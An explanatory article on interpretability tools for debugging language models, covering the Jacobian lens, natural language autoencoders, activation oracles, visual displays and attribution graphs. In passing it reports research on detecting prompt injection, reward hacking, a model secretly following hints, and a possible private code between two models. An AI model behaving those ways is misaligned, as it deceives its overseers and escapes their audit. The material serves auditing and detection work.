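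Averaging over later positions reveals concepts that the model won't need until several tokens later. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, illustrates this with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up basketball as soon as it processes "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A lens based only on the next token would be unlikely to show "basketball" there. The review notes that versions of the Jacobian lens limited to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly in the quantitative tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from the later tokens.

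Fitting a lens takes one backward pass, the calculation that produces slopes, for each number in the residual stream and each prompt, so a model 7,168 numbers wide needs about seven million passes for 1,000 prompts. Far fewer prompts are enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses. The replication in the review used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B and four for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where fitting took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. *Jacobian Lens*, a folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains fitted lenses for several models.

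The lens can show steps of reasoning that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens's lists for the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 directly, but the lens ranks 21 first in one layer, 42 some layers later and 49 only near the end. The lens's lists are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show just the next token.

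### Why the tuned lens skips to the output

The tuned lens also has one linear map per layer, but each map is trained to predict the model's final output. This training rewards the map for using any clue that helps predict the answer, even if the model has not computed the answer yet. One question required identifying Mars before giving the answer, "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens also showed "Mars" in some layers, but ranked it below its guesses at the output.

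The review explains the difference mathematically. The tuned lens is trained to predict what the final layer usually contains when a certain activation occurs, so its output includes everything the model is likely to work out before that layer. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change to the activation that is too small to trigger much further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains.

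Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose unspoken intermediate concepts were known. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worse than even the logit lens. The tuned lens's advantage in the early layers was largely illusory, because it came from a constant that its map adds regardless of the input.

The order is reversed for predicting the next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three through most of the network. This also explains why the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which tested how well each lens recovered the model's own next token. A debugger can use both kinds of information but should label them differently, because a user who takes the tuned lens for a record of the model's reasoning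 will think the model reached its answer much earlier than it did.

### Swapping one word for another

A word in the lens is of little use to a debugger if the model doesn't use the direction behind it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. When the category was sports, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activation and left the rest of it alone:

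$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The two columns of *V* are the lens vectors for the two words, which are the directions in the residual stream that the lens associates with them. *V*<sup>+</sup> (the pseudoinverse of *V*) gives the amount of each, and σ swaps the two amounts. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". Over many trials, all with replacement words from outside the model's ten most likely answers, the replacement reached the top five 88% of the time.

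The researchers then tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. To get a vector for each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into the part that 16 lens vectors could reproduce, typically 6 to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. With every change scaled to the same size, swapping the lens parts succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainders in only 5%. Even those successes seem to have depended on the lens directions, because the effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant lens values fixed.

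This result was partly expected, because the lens consists of directions that affect what the model says, and the experiment measured what it said. A second experiment is more convincing because the swapped concept is not the answer. It used 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the spider in the question about legs. Swapping the lens part of the middle concept changed the final answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the relevant lens values were held fixed.

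These experiments also show that variance explained is a poor measure of importance. The lens part accounts for a small share of the variation in a concept vector but most of its effect on the answer. A translation that reproduces 80% of the variance in an activation could therefore miss what the user is looking for.

Some processing bypasses the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about the passage. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish. A word's absence from the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model isn't using the information.

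The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that the model reads, shows up as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate, and some lists make no sense to anyone. What a user can see depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes whole Chinese phrases, and the replication in the review found tokens for "what does it mean" appearing where a sentence's genre was unclear. An English-centred vocabulary may have no single token for that idea.

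### Natural language autoencoders

Sentences can express relations between concepts that a list of words leaves out. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) obtained descriptions of the model's activations that focused on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

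A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed written instruction containing a placeholder token. The software replaces that token's starting vector with the activation, scaled by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description *z*, one token at a time.

The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description. It has the same design but keeps just the layers up to layer ℓ, the one from which the activation came, usually in the middle or later part of the model. A learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training minimises the average squared error of this estimate:

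$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\Big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

*AV* stands for the verbalizer and *AR* for the reconstructor. The idea is that a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in it. The score is the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that gave this average every time would score 0.

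Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give both copies of the language model a warm start before the main training, because a model that has not been trained on its own middle-layer activations in place of tokens outputs nonsense when given one. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text so far. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4.

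A summary of the text is only a rough guide to the activation, because the activation may omit much of the text and contain conclusions that the text doesn't state. The next stage improves the descriptions with reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of each word. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Descriptions with a smaller squared error earn a higher reward, and training makes the better descriptions in the group more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time, using ordinary regression.

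Variance explained rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance. The swap experiments give reason not to assume that the remaining 20 to 40% is unimportant.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which an odd phrase stands for some property of the activation. The warm start and a penalty that discourages the verbalizer's word choice from drifting too far make this less likely. The descriptions stay readable and keep the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings. But they can contain made-up details, such as a claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Claims that recur at several neighbouring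 tokens are more often true, so it helps to read a few descriptions together.

The reconstructor also lets users steer the model by editing the description. It builds one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and users add the difference to the model's own activation. This succeeded about half the time in an experiment on planned rhymes.

### Activation oracles

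An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation as input and answers questions about it. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know. For example, they put a fact into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), record an activation and ask the oracle about that fact. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues named these models and showed that their answers improve if the oracle is first trained to reconstruct the text that produced an activation.

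Oracles suit users with a specific question, such as whether the model believes it is taking a test. Researchers don't have known answers to such questions, because they know what they wrote in the prompt but not what the model concluded from it. An oracle trained on facts about the prompt therefore has to generalise to the model's conclusions. NLA training avoids this problem because each description is checked by reconstructing the activation from it. But an NLA describes whatever most helps the reconstruction, which may not include what the user wants to know.

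### Choosing a translation

| Unit | Training needed | Cost of a reading | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | None, apart from finding labels | Almost nothing | All of the feed-forward networks, but not the residual stream | Label gives only the main meaning |
| SAE features | A dictionary for each recording point | Low | Most of an activation, with unpredictable gaps | Label is too narrow or wrong |
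| Logit lens | None | One pass through the output matrix | Later layers, single tokens | Noise in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | One linear map per layer | As above, plus one small matrix | The coming output | Shows the answer too early |
| Jacobian lens | Slopes from about 10 to 1,000 prompts | As for the tuned lens | Middle and later layers, single tokens | Misses concepts without a token |
| Activation oracle | Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | One generated answer | Questions like those in training | Wrong answers to unfamiliar questions |
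| NLA | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of two large models | One generated description | One layer, anything a short text can express | False details |

Translating activations into sentences takes far more compute than translating them into words. With 200-token descriptions, an NLA would have to generate two million tokens to describe every position of a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer. A Jacobian lens needs only a few matrix multiplications per token and layer.

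Gurnee and colleagues also gave these tools to an automated auditing agent. According to the review, the Jacobian lens did moderately better than SAEs and in some settings about as well as NLAs, but it was much worse at finding language switching and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The review suggests that reward hacking may be hard to express in single tokens, since a word like "reward" is ambiguous. It rates the lens as clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less so for confirming them. One reader replied with a test on a model that secretly followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, but the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

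A sensible approach is to run the Jacobian lens over the whole transcript first, then generate NLA descriptions only around the few tokens where the lens shows an unexpected word such as "fake" or "trick". Agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than it seems. According to the review, their results are likely to be correlated because both rely on how the model represents words. The user still has to test the explanation by steering.

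## Drawing the state so that a person can read it

An 80-layer model processing 10,000 tokens produces a grid of 800,000 cells, one for each layer at each token. An ordinary screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels has fewer than three pixels for each cell, and each cell stands for thousands of numbers. Translating each cell into a word takes even more space, because a readable word needs roughly 60 by 15 pixels. A full screen has room for about 2,300 words, enough for 25 layers of a 92-token text.

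Most visual tools follow computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 1996 advice to give an overview first, let the user zoom and filter, and show details on demand. A debugger's overview could be a block of 100 by 100 marks, one per token, each coloured by the highest output of any probe at that token. Averaging over 80 layers would hide a signal that lasts for only three of them, while taking the maximum would pick up noise from some layer at nearly every token.

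A user could filter the display to keep only the cells where a word from a watch list ranks highly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "ERROR" appeared in the Jacobian lens when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out. "Injection" and "fake" appeared when it read search results containing a hidden attack.

LSTMVis, which Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues released in 2016, displayed the internal state of LSTMs, a kind of network that was common in language processing before transformers. It drew each number in the network's state as a line running along the text. Hundreds of overlapping lines were unreadable, so the user selected a phrase and the tool kept only the numbers that stayed high throughout it. It then searched for other phrases with the same pattern. If these were all noun phrases, for example, the user had a first guess about what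 those numbers tracked.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers led designers to display attention, although researchers still disagree about how well attention weights explain an output.

### The grid of layers and positions

The viewer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows which concepts the Jacobian lens finds at each point in a text, and in which layers they appear. Its main panel is a grid of layers and token positions, with the lens's top word in each cell. Clicking a cell opens the full ranking for that position in every layer, and for that layer at every position. The user can also pin a word, which adds a heat map of its rank in every cell and a chart of how the rank changes.

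Pinning is necessary because the grid prints only one word per cell, while Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens directions are active at once in a typical cell in the middle layers. The teaching chapter *The Jacobian lens* uses a French sentence about the season after summer as an example. Both "season" and "summer" rank about first or second in the same layers, so the grid can show only one of them in a cell. A pin follows only one token, however, and "Five" and "five" are separate tokens, so a blank heat map may only mean that the user pinned the wrong spelling.

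The grid also leaves out some layers. Gurnee and colleagues show 25 evenly spaced ones, relabelled from 0 to 100, so the grid can miss a concept that lasts for only one layer. In the public version of the viewer, according to the guide to its code, *Jacobian Lens*, the bottom row is the model's actual output, so readers follow each column downwards. Some other tools put the output at the top. Anyone can try the grid on Neuronpedia, whose *Jacobian Lens* post lists ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

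### Reading the counting example

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, the model answered "One. Two. Three. Four. Five." The grid over this answer has three bands.

| Rows | Words in the cells | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | Mostly noise | The lens can't read these layers |
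| About 38 to 92 | "counting", "halfway", "done", "thoughts", "AI", "claude", "consciousness" | Concepts active during the count |
| About 92 to 100 | The next token | The output taking shape |

In the column just before the model writes "Three", the bottom cell must contain "Three", because that row is the output. In the middle band, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" rank highly, although the answer consists only of numbers. The second half of the instruction therefore affected the model's state, but its effect is not visible in the text. In the top third of the column, even a striking word means little.

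The next step is to read across the columns. "Halfway" and "done" are the most informative pins because they occur in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as the model keeping track of its progress. If so, the rank charts should show "halfway" climbing near the middle of the count and "done" near the end, whereas words merely associated with counting would stay level from "One" to "Five".

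Other pins are weaker evidence. "Counting" is close to a word in the prompt. The Decoder lists "five" among the words that don't appear in the output, but it appears in both the output and the prompt. A viewer could prevent such mistakes by greying out any word that already occurs in the text. Words like "consciousness" don't show that the model examined its own state, since the word "introspect" alone might evoke them. Comparing the grid with one for plain "Count to five" would show how much the extra request changed, though not whether the model introspected.

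Gurnee and colleagues describe another column in more detail. They told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and read the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". Down the column, the lens shows "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word being copied. The order of the rows matches the steps of the calculation. The target concepts almost never appeared when the researchers didn't tell the model to think about something else, so the copied sentence alone doesn't explain them.

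### Feature pages and concept search

A grid shows only one run, so a user who wants to know what a feature responds to in general needs a page about that feature. Neuronpedia's pages show texts that activate the feature, with the tokens that activate it most strongly highlighted. They also show the words that the feature makes more or less likely and a short label. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of this data.

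Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia's data for Gemma 2, whose examples come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens. The passages total 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that responds once in a million tokens would have about five examples.

To catch labels that oversimplify a feature, Li and colleagues plot each passage by two rankings, how strongly it activates the feature and how closely its meaning matches the label. Passages that rank high on the first and low on the second show what the label leaves out. One feature was labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics", but the plot showed that a passage about a factory also activated it strongly. The feature was partly detecting the word "plant", so a debugger that displayed only the label would have wrongly marked a sentence about a car plant as being about botany.

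In many recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, a gate and an input, and either can be positive or negative. A page that sorts a neuron's examples only by this value would mix cases where both numbers are positive with cases where both are negative, and these can have quite different functions. GLUScope (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) avoids this by showing separate examples for each of the four combinations of signs, along with how often each one occurs.

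Someone looking for a fault may not know which feature to open. The SAEfarer tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists all of a classifier's features in one table, with an error rate, a histogram of activations and the top example for each. Sorting the table by error rate shows features connected with the model's mistakes, including ones nobody would have searched for.

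ConceptViz starts from a concept and finds where the model represents it. In Gemma-2-2b, it searches about 426,000 features, 16,384 for each of the 26 layers. When a user types a concept such as "plant", the tool compares the query with every feature's label and ranks the layers by how many of their features are among the closest 10, 100 and 1,000 matches. The user can then open a feature from the top-ranked layer, test it on new sentences and use it to steer the model.

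This kind of search finds only features whose labels fit the query. ConceptViz partly addresses this by letting the user pick a token and list every feature active there, whatever its label. In one session, a user started from names like "Superman" and found a second feature for fictional heroes. It responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Monkey King Sun Wukong, so it seemed to track entertainment franchises more than heroes.

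### Flow diagrams

A grid shows what is present in each cell but not how it got there. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, add a Sankey diagram, a drawing in which the width of each band gives the size of a flow. The bands run from the lower layers up to the predicted token and pass through the attention heads and feed-forward networks on the way. The tool sets their widths by working backwards from the output. At each layer, the share it assigns to attention is

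$$\frac{\lVert a^{(\ell)}\rVert}{\lVert a^{(\ell)}\rVert + \lVert h^{(\ell-1)}\rVert}$$

where *a* is what attention adds and *h* is the state before the addition. A similar formula gives the share of the feed-forward network. The diagram for a whole 32-layer model would be very tall, so Brunello and colleagues show the last five layers and let the user hide all but the largest attention bands.

Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a mistake by Mistral 7B, which was asked to reverse the digits of 13843234 and wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. On the tool's grid, the probabilities for the wrong digit rose about one layer later than those for the correct digits. The feed-forward network near layer 29 had added an "8", but this never reached the output. In the Sankey diagram, that network carried 1.7% of the flow, while other blocks at the same layer carried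 at least 1.8%. The researchers suggest that the model computed the right digit and then failed to carry it forward. When they injected an "8" into the state, the two digits came out in the right order, but the model added an extra 3 at the end.

The grid is the better evidence. A gap of 0.1 percentage points could easily be ordinary variation, and the swap experiments with the Jacobian lens showed that the size of a contribution doesn't reliably indicate its effect. The injection is weaker evidence than it seems, because pushing an "8" into a late layer would probably produce an 8 whatever had caused the mistake. Attribution graphs are designed to measure influence more directly.

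Drawing attention as lines between words can also mislead. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The words alone don't explain this link, because an earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and stored features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head seems to pick out places that don't belong with the others. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A flow diagram should therefore show the features at both ends of a line as well as the words.

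### Maps and their distortions

Some tools draw activations or features as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together. This helps a user see what kinds of state a model has and which of them may be related. The best-known early example is the Activation Atlas, which Shan Carter and colleagues published in 2019. They ran a million images through Inception v1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, and took one activation from each. They laid the activations out on a plane, divided it into squares, and generated a picture of what the average activation in each square represented.

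One picture in the map's region for great white sharks seemed to contain the stitching of a baseball. Carter and colleagues added a small baseball to a photo of a grey whale, and the model classified the edited photo as a great white shark. They got the idea from the map but tested it on the model itself, so the result didn't depend on the map being accurate.

A flat map can't preserve every distance in a high-dimensional space. In 8,192 dimensions, 8,193 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a screen only three can. Each mapping method loses something different. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most and drops the rest. This can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so groups that look separate on the map are separate in the full space, but groups that overlap on the map may also be separate there.

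t-SNE, another common method, tries to keep neighbours together. It first turns the distances between the original points *x* into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It averages the two directions of each pair to get *p<sub>ij</sub>*. It then moves the points *y* around the map until similar probabilities *q<sub>ij</sub>*, calculated from the distances on the map, come as close as possible to these. The quantity it minimises is

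$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The method chooses a separate σ for every point so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours, a number set by the perplexity parameter. σ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, which removes most of the difference in density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can end up the same size on the map. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Values of *p* are near zero whether two clusters are far apart or ten times further apart, so the formula hardly distinguishes the two cases.

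*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), by Wattenberg, Viégas and Ian Johnson, shows a t-SNE plot in which a cluster ten times as spread out as its neighbour looks about the same size. It also shows that random noise can form convincing clumps when the perplexity is low.

UMAP, which the Activation Atlas and ConceptViz use, has similar weaknesses. It scales the distances around each point according to how far away that point's nearest neighbours are, then pulls neighbours together and pushes randomly chosen other points away. One setting controls how tightly points can pack, so the size of a cluster depends partly on the value the designer chooses. Li and colleagues say that UMAP preserves global structure as well as local relationships, but the gaps between distant groups also depend on the starting layout.

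The map is also limited in a way that a user could easily miss, because it places features by the text of their labels, not by their directions in the model. Two features lie close together if an embedding model gives their labels similar vectors, even if the model under study uses them differently.

In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues treat PCA maps as a source of guesses, because a visible separation may have no effect on what the head does. For a head already known to measure line widths, PCA gave separate clusters for three behaviours: connecting the two halves of a year, connecting the pieces of a long word and looking back to the previous line break. For another head, it gave one continuous cloud, which didn't settle whether the head had one function or several. Attention patterns, another display in HeadVis, suggested that the first head handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but testing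 every year in a fixed sentence showed that its strong response stopped at 1986.

A user who finds an interesting cluster should redraw the map with different settings and starting points, then measure the distances in the original space. Clusters that pass both checks are worth testing by steering.

### Instrument panels for ordinary users

A year after proposing dashboards for chatbots, Viégas and Wattenberg built one with colleagues. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, which places four gauges beside a chat with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Linear probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the residual stream. Users can also pin a value to steer the model.

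Nineteen people, mostly students or researchers, asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a travel plan and an exercise routine. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, a window with gauges for another, and a window with gauges and controls for the third. After six turns, the gauges for users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 94 to 98% on the artificial conversations used to develop the probes. Across all turns, the gauges were right more often for men (70.4%) than women (58.6%).

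These figures compare the gauges' readings with the users' actual traits, so they don't measure whether the gauges show the model's state correctly. One man's gauge identified him as a woman while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him. Despite the error about his gender, the gauge apparently showed the model's state correctly, as a debugger should.

The controls exposed several biases. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day itinerary after setting socioeconomic status to low, which the researchers hadn't expected. In their own tests, the same change made the chatbot claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. Nearly half the participants found biased answers. Participants rated their desire to see the gauges at 6.11 out of 7 on average, though five found it uncomfortable to watch the chatbot infer who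 they were.

A newer study had more participants and a control group. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Some of them then saw a circular chart predicting how empathetic, sycophantic or toxic the chatbot would be. The prediction projects the activation *a* at the last token of the instructions onto a direction *b* for each trait:

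$$s = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert}$$

People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more, but they didn't revise their instructions more often. Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, and Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But participants made these predictions before seeing the chart, so the result can't show whether the chart helped. The
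 study also compared the predictions with the scores, not with the chatbots' behaviour. The scores had passed only a limited check of whether they matched the trait levels requested in artificial instructions. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variance in the scores for five traits but only 34% for hallucination. Because the chart may be wrong, it is doubtful that the increase in trust is a benefit.

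Gauges of what the model is doing would be more useful for finding faults than gauges of how it represents the user. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2024 dashboard as a precedent and studies probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes.

### Satisfaction and correct answers

Most studies of these displays measure what people think of them. In Li and colleagues' ConceptViz study, 12 computer science students searched for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and then explored a topic of their own. Their average rating of the tool on each question was between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. The paper doesn't report how many students found the right feature. The SAEfarer study gave participants 30 minutes with a news classifier and asked open questions, such as which features were associated with its mistakes.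 Such sessions help designers improve a tool, but they can't show whether users diagnose faults correctly.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how accurately people could tell which of two text samples from AI agents came from early in training and which from late. Participants judged the pairs with and without a hint about how behaviour had changed, and some of the hints came from SAE features. The study collected 277 responses from 32 people on 18 hints. The best hint raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and most of the hints from SAE features helped. One lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several of the samples didn't contain the behaviour it described.

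The individual figures are rough because each hint had only about 15 responses. The harmful hint is still a useful warning that a real feature can mislead people about the texts in front of them. The study also tested short descriptions, not charts or maps, so it doesn't show which visual design works best. Hutter and Pradel counted the bugs that people found, but their debugger covered only an agent's messages and tool calls. A similar test for internal states would plant known faults in a model and count how many faults people found with each display.

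### When software reads the display

If a viewer listed 25 words in each of the 800,000 cells, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 1,300 hours to read them all, so software has to do most of the reading. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform whose agent plans experiments on a model, runs them and returns the results to the user. Goodfire promises that Silico can debug failures and tell whether a prediction rests on real understanding or a spurious correlation. The company gives no error rates or comparisons with human investigators there, so its claims are hard to assess.

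An agent is well suited to checking a stated hypothesis against every example. Luger and colleagues say they could have done this for one of the heads they studied if they had been able to describe its function clearly. Because they couldn't, they looked only at a small sample of examples, which all seemed to fit the same loose pattern.

People make some discoveries by looking at things they had no reason to check. Luger and colleagues were browsing the line-width head's examples when they noticed that it also handled years, and TalkTuner's users found a bias that its designers hadn't thought to test. An agent might make such discoveries too, but only if someone has asked it to explore and it recognises what is worth reporting. Its summary can also contain invented details, as can the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. If the agent runs on the model under study, it may overlook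 the same things the model does.

A person who reads only the agent's summary can't see what the agent passed over. The agent should link every claim to the tokens and layers behind it, so that the user can check those cells. The debugger should also show the user a small random sample of cells that the agent didn't mention, to give a rough idea of what the summaries leave out.

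## Tracing a wrong output back to its cause

Fixing a fault requires knowing what caused it, but a display may show only that something odd happened at a certain token. A sensible search has five steps: reproduce the fault, find the token where the model settles on the wrong output, trace the influences on that token backwards, form a hypothesis about the cause, and change the model's internal state to see whether the fault goes away.

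### Finding where to start

Replaying the recorded tokens reproduces one failing run. To measure how often the fault occurs, the user has to sample the same prompt many times, and will need that failure rate later to judge a repair. It helps to cut the prompt to the shortest version that still fails, because longer prompts activate more features. A nearly identical prompt that works is also useful, since any difference between the two runs is a possible cause of the fault.

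A model can settle on a mistake well before it appears in the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break.

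A user can look for the point where an answer went wrong without reading any activations, by having the model finish the answer several times from each of several positions. If a tenth of the endings are wrong when the model continues from token 300 and nearly all are wrong from token 310, the answer probably went wrong between those two tokens. Halving the search interval each time requires testing about ten positions in a 1,000-token answer.

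### Transcoders and the replacement model

The next step is to find out what pushed the model towards the wrong token. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and by how much, in producing one output. The version described here comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

The main obstacle is that feed-forward neurons are nonlinear. Doubling an input may more than double a neuron's output or leave it at zero, so credit for the output can't be divided cleanly among several inputs. A sparse autoencoder doesn't help much, because it describes the state at one point, and any influence on the next layer still passes through the neurons. A transcoder is trained to produce a feed-forward network's output from its input, so it can replace the neurons.

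Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{e}^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat m^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{d}^{(k\to\ell)} a^{(k)}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream, *a* holds the feature strengths, and *m̂* approximates the feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

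Letting each transcoder feature write to many layers shortens the graph, because models often repeat the same information layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. But if the original model depends on that chain, the shorter graph leaves it out.

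Replacing all of a model's feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a debugger can't use a replacement model that gives a different answer on half of these prompts.

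Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one, and the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

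### How an edge gets its weight

Once these parts are frozen, a feature's influence on a later one is linear until it reaches the later feature's threshold. The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(d_s^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top} J_\ell\, e_t$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the strength of the source, *d<sub>s</sub>* is the vector it writes at each layer, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is the direction the target reads. *J* describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from one to the other. Like the Jacobian lens, it is a table of slopes, but it applies to one prompt and leaves out every path through another feature, because those paths have their own edges.

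The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature (strength 4, weight 0.5), a "capital" feature (strength 3, weight 0.4) and a correction term that contributes −0.7. The edges are 2, 1.2 and −0.7, which sum to 2.5. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active with a value of 2.5. Without "Texas", it would receive only 0.5 and stay off.

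The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent computation that the transcoder failed to capture. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a user who traces a fault back to one can't trace it any further.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software has to prune the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node to sum to 1. If *N* is the resulting table, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

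$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score is roughly the share of influence that the remaining features explain. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87.

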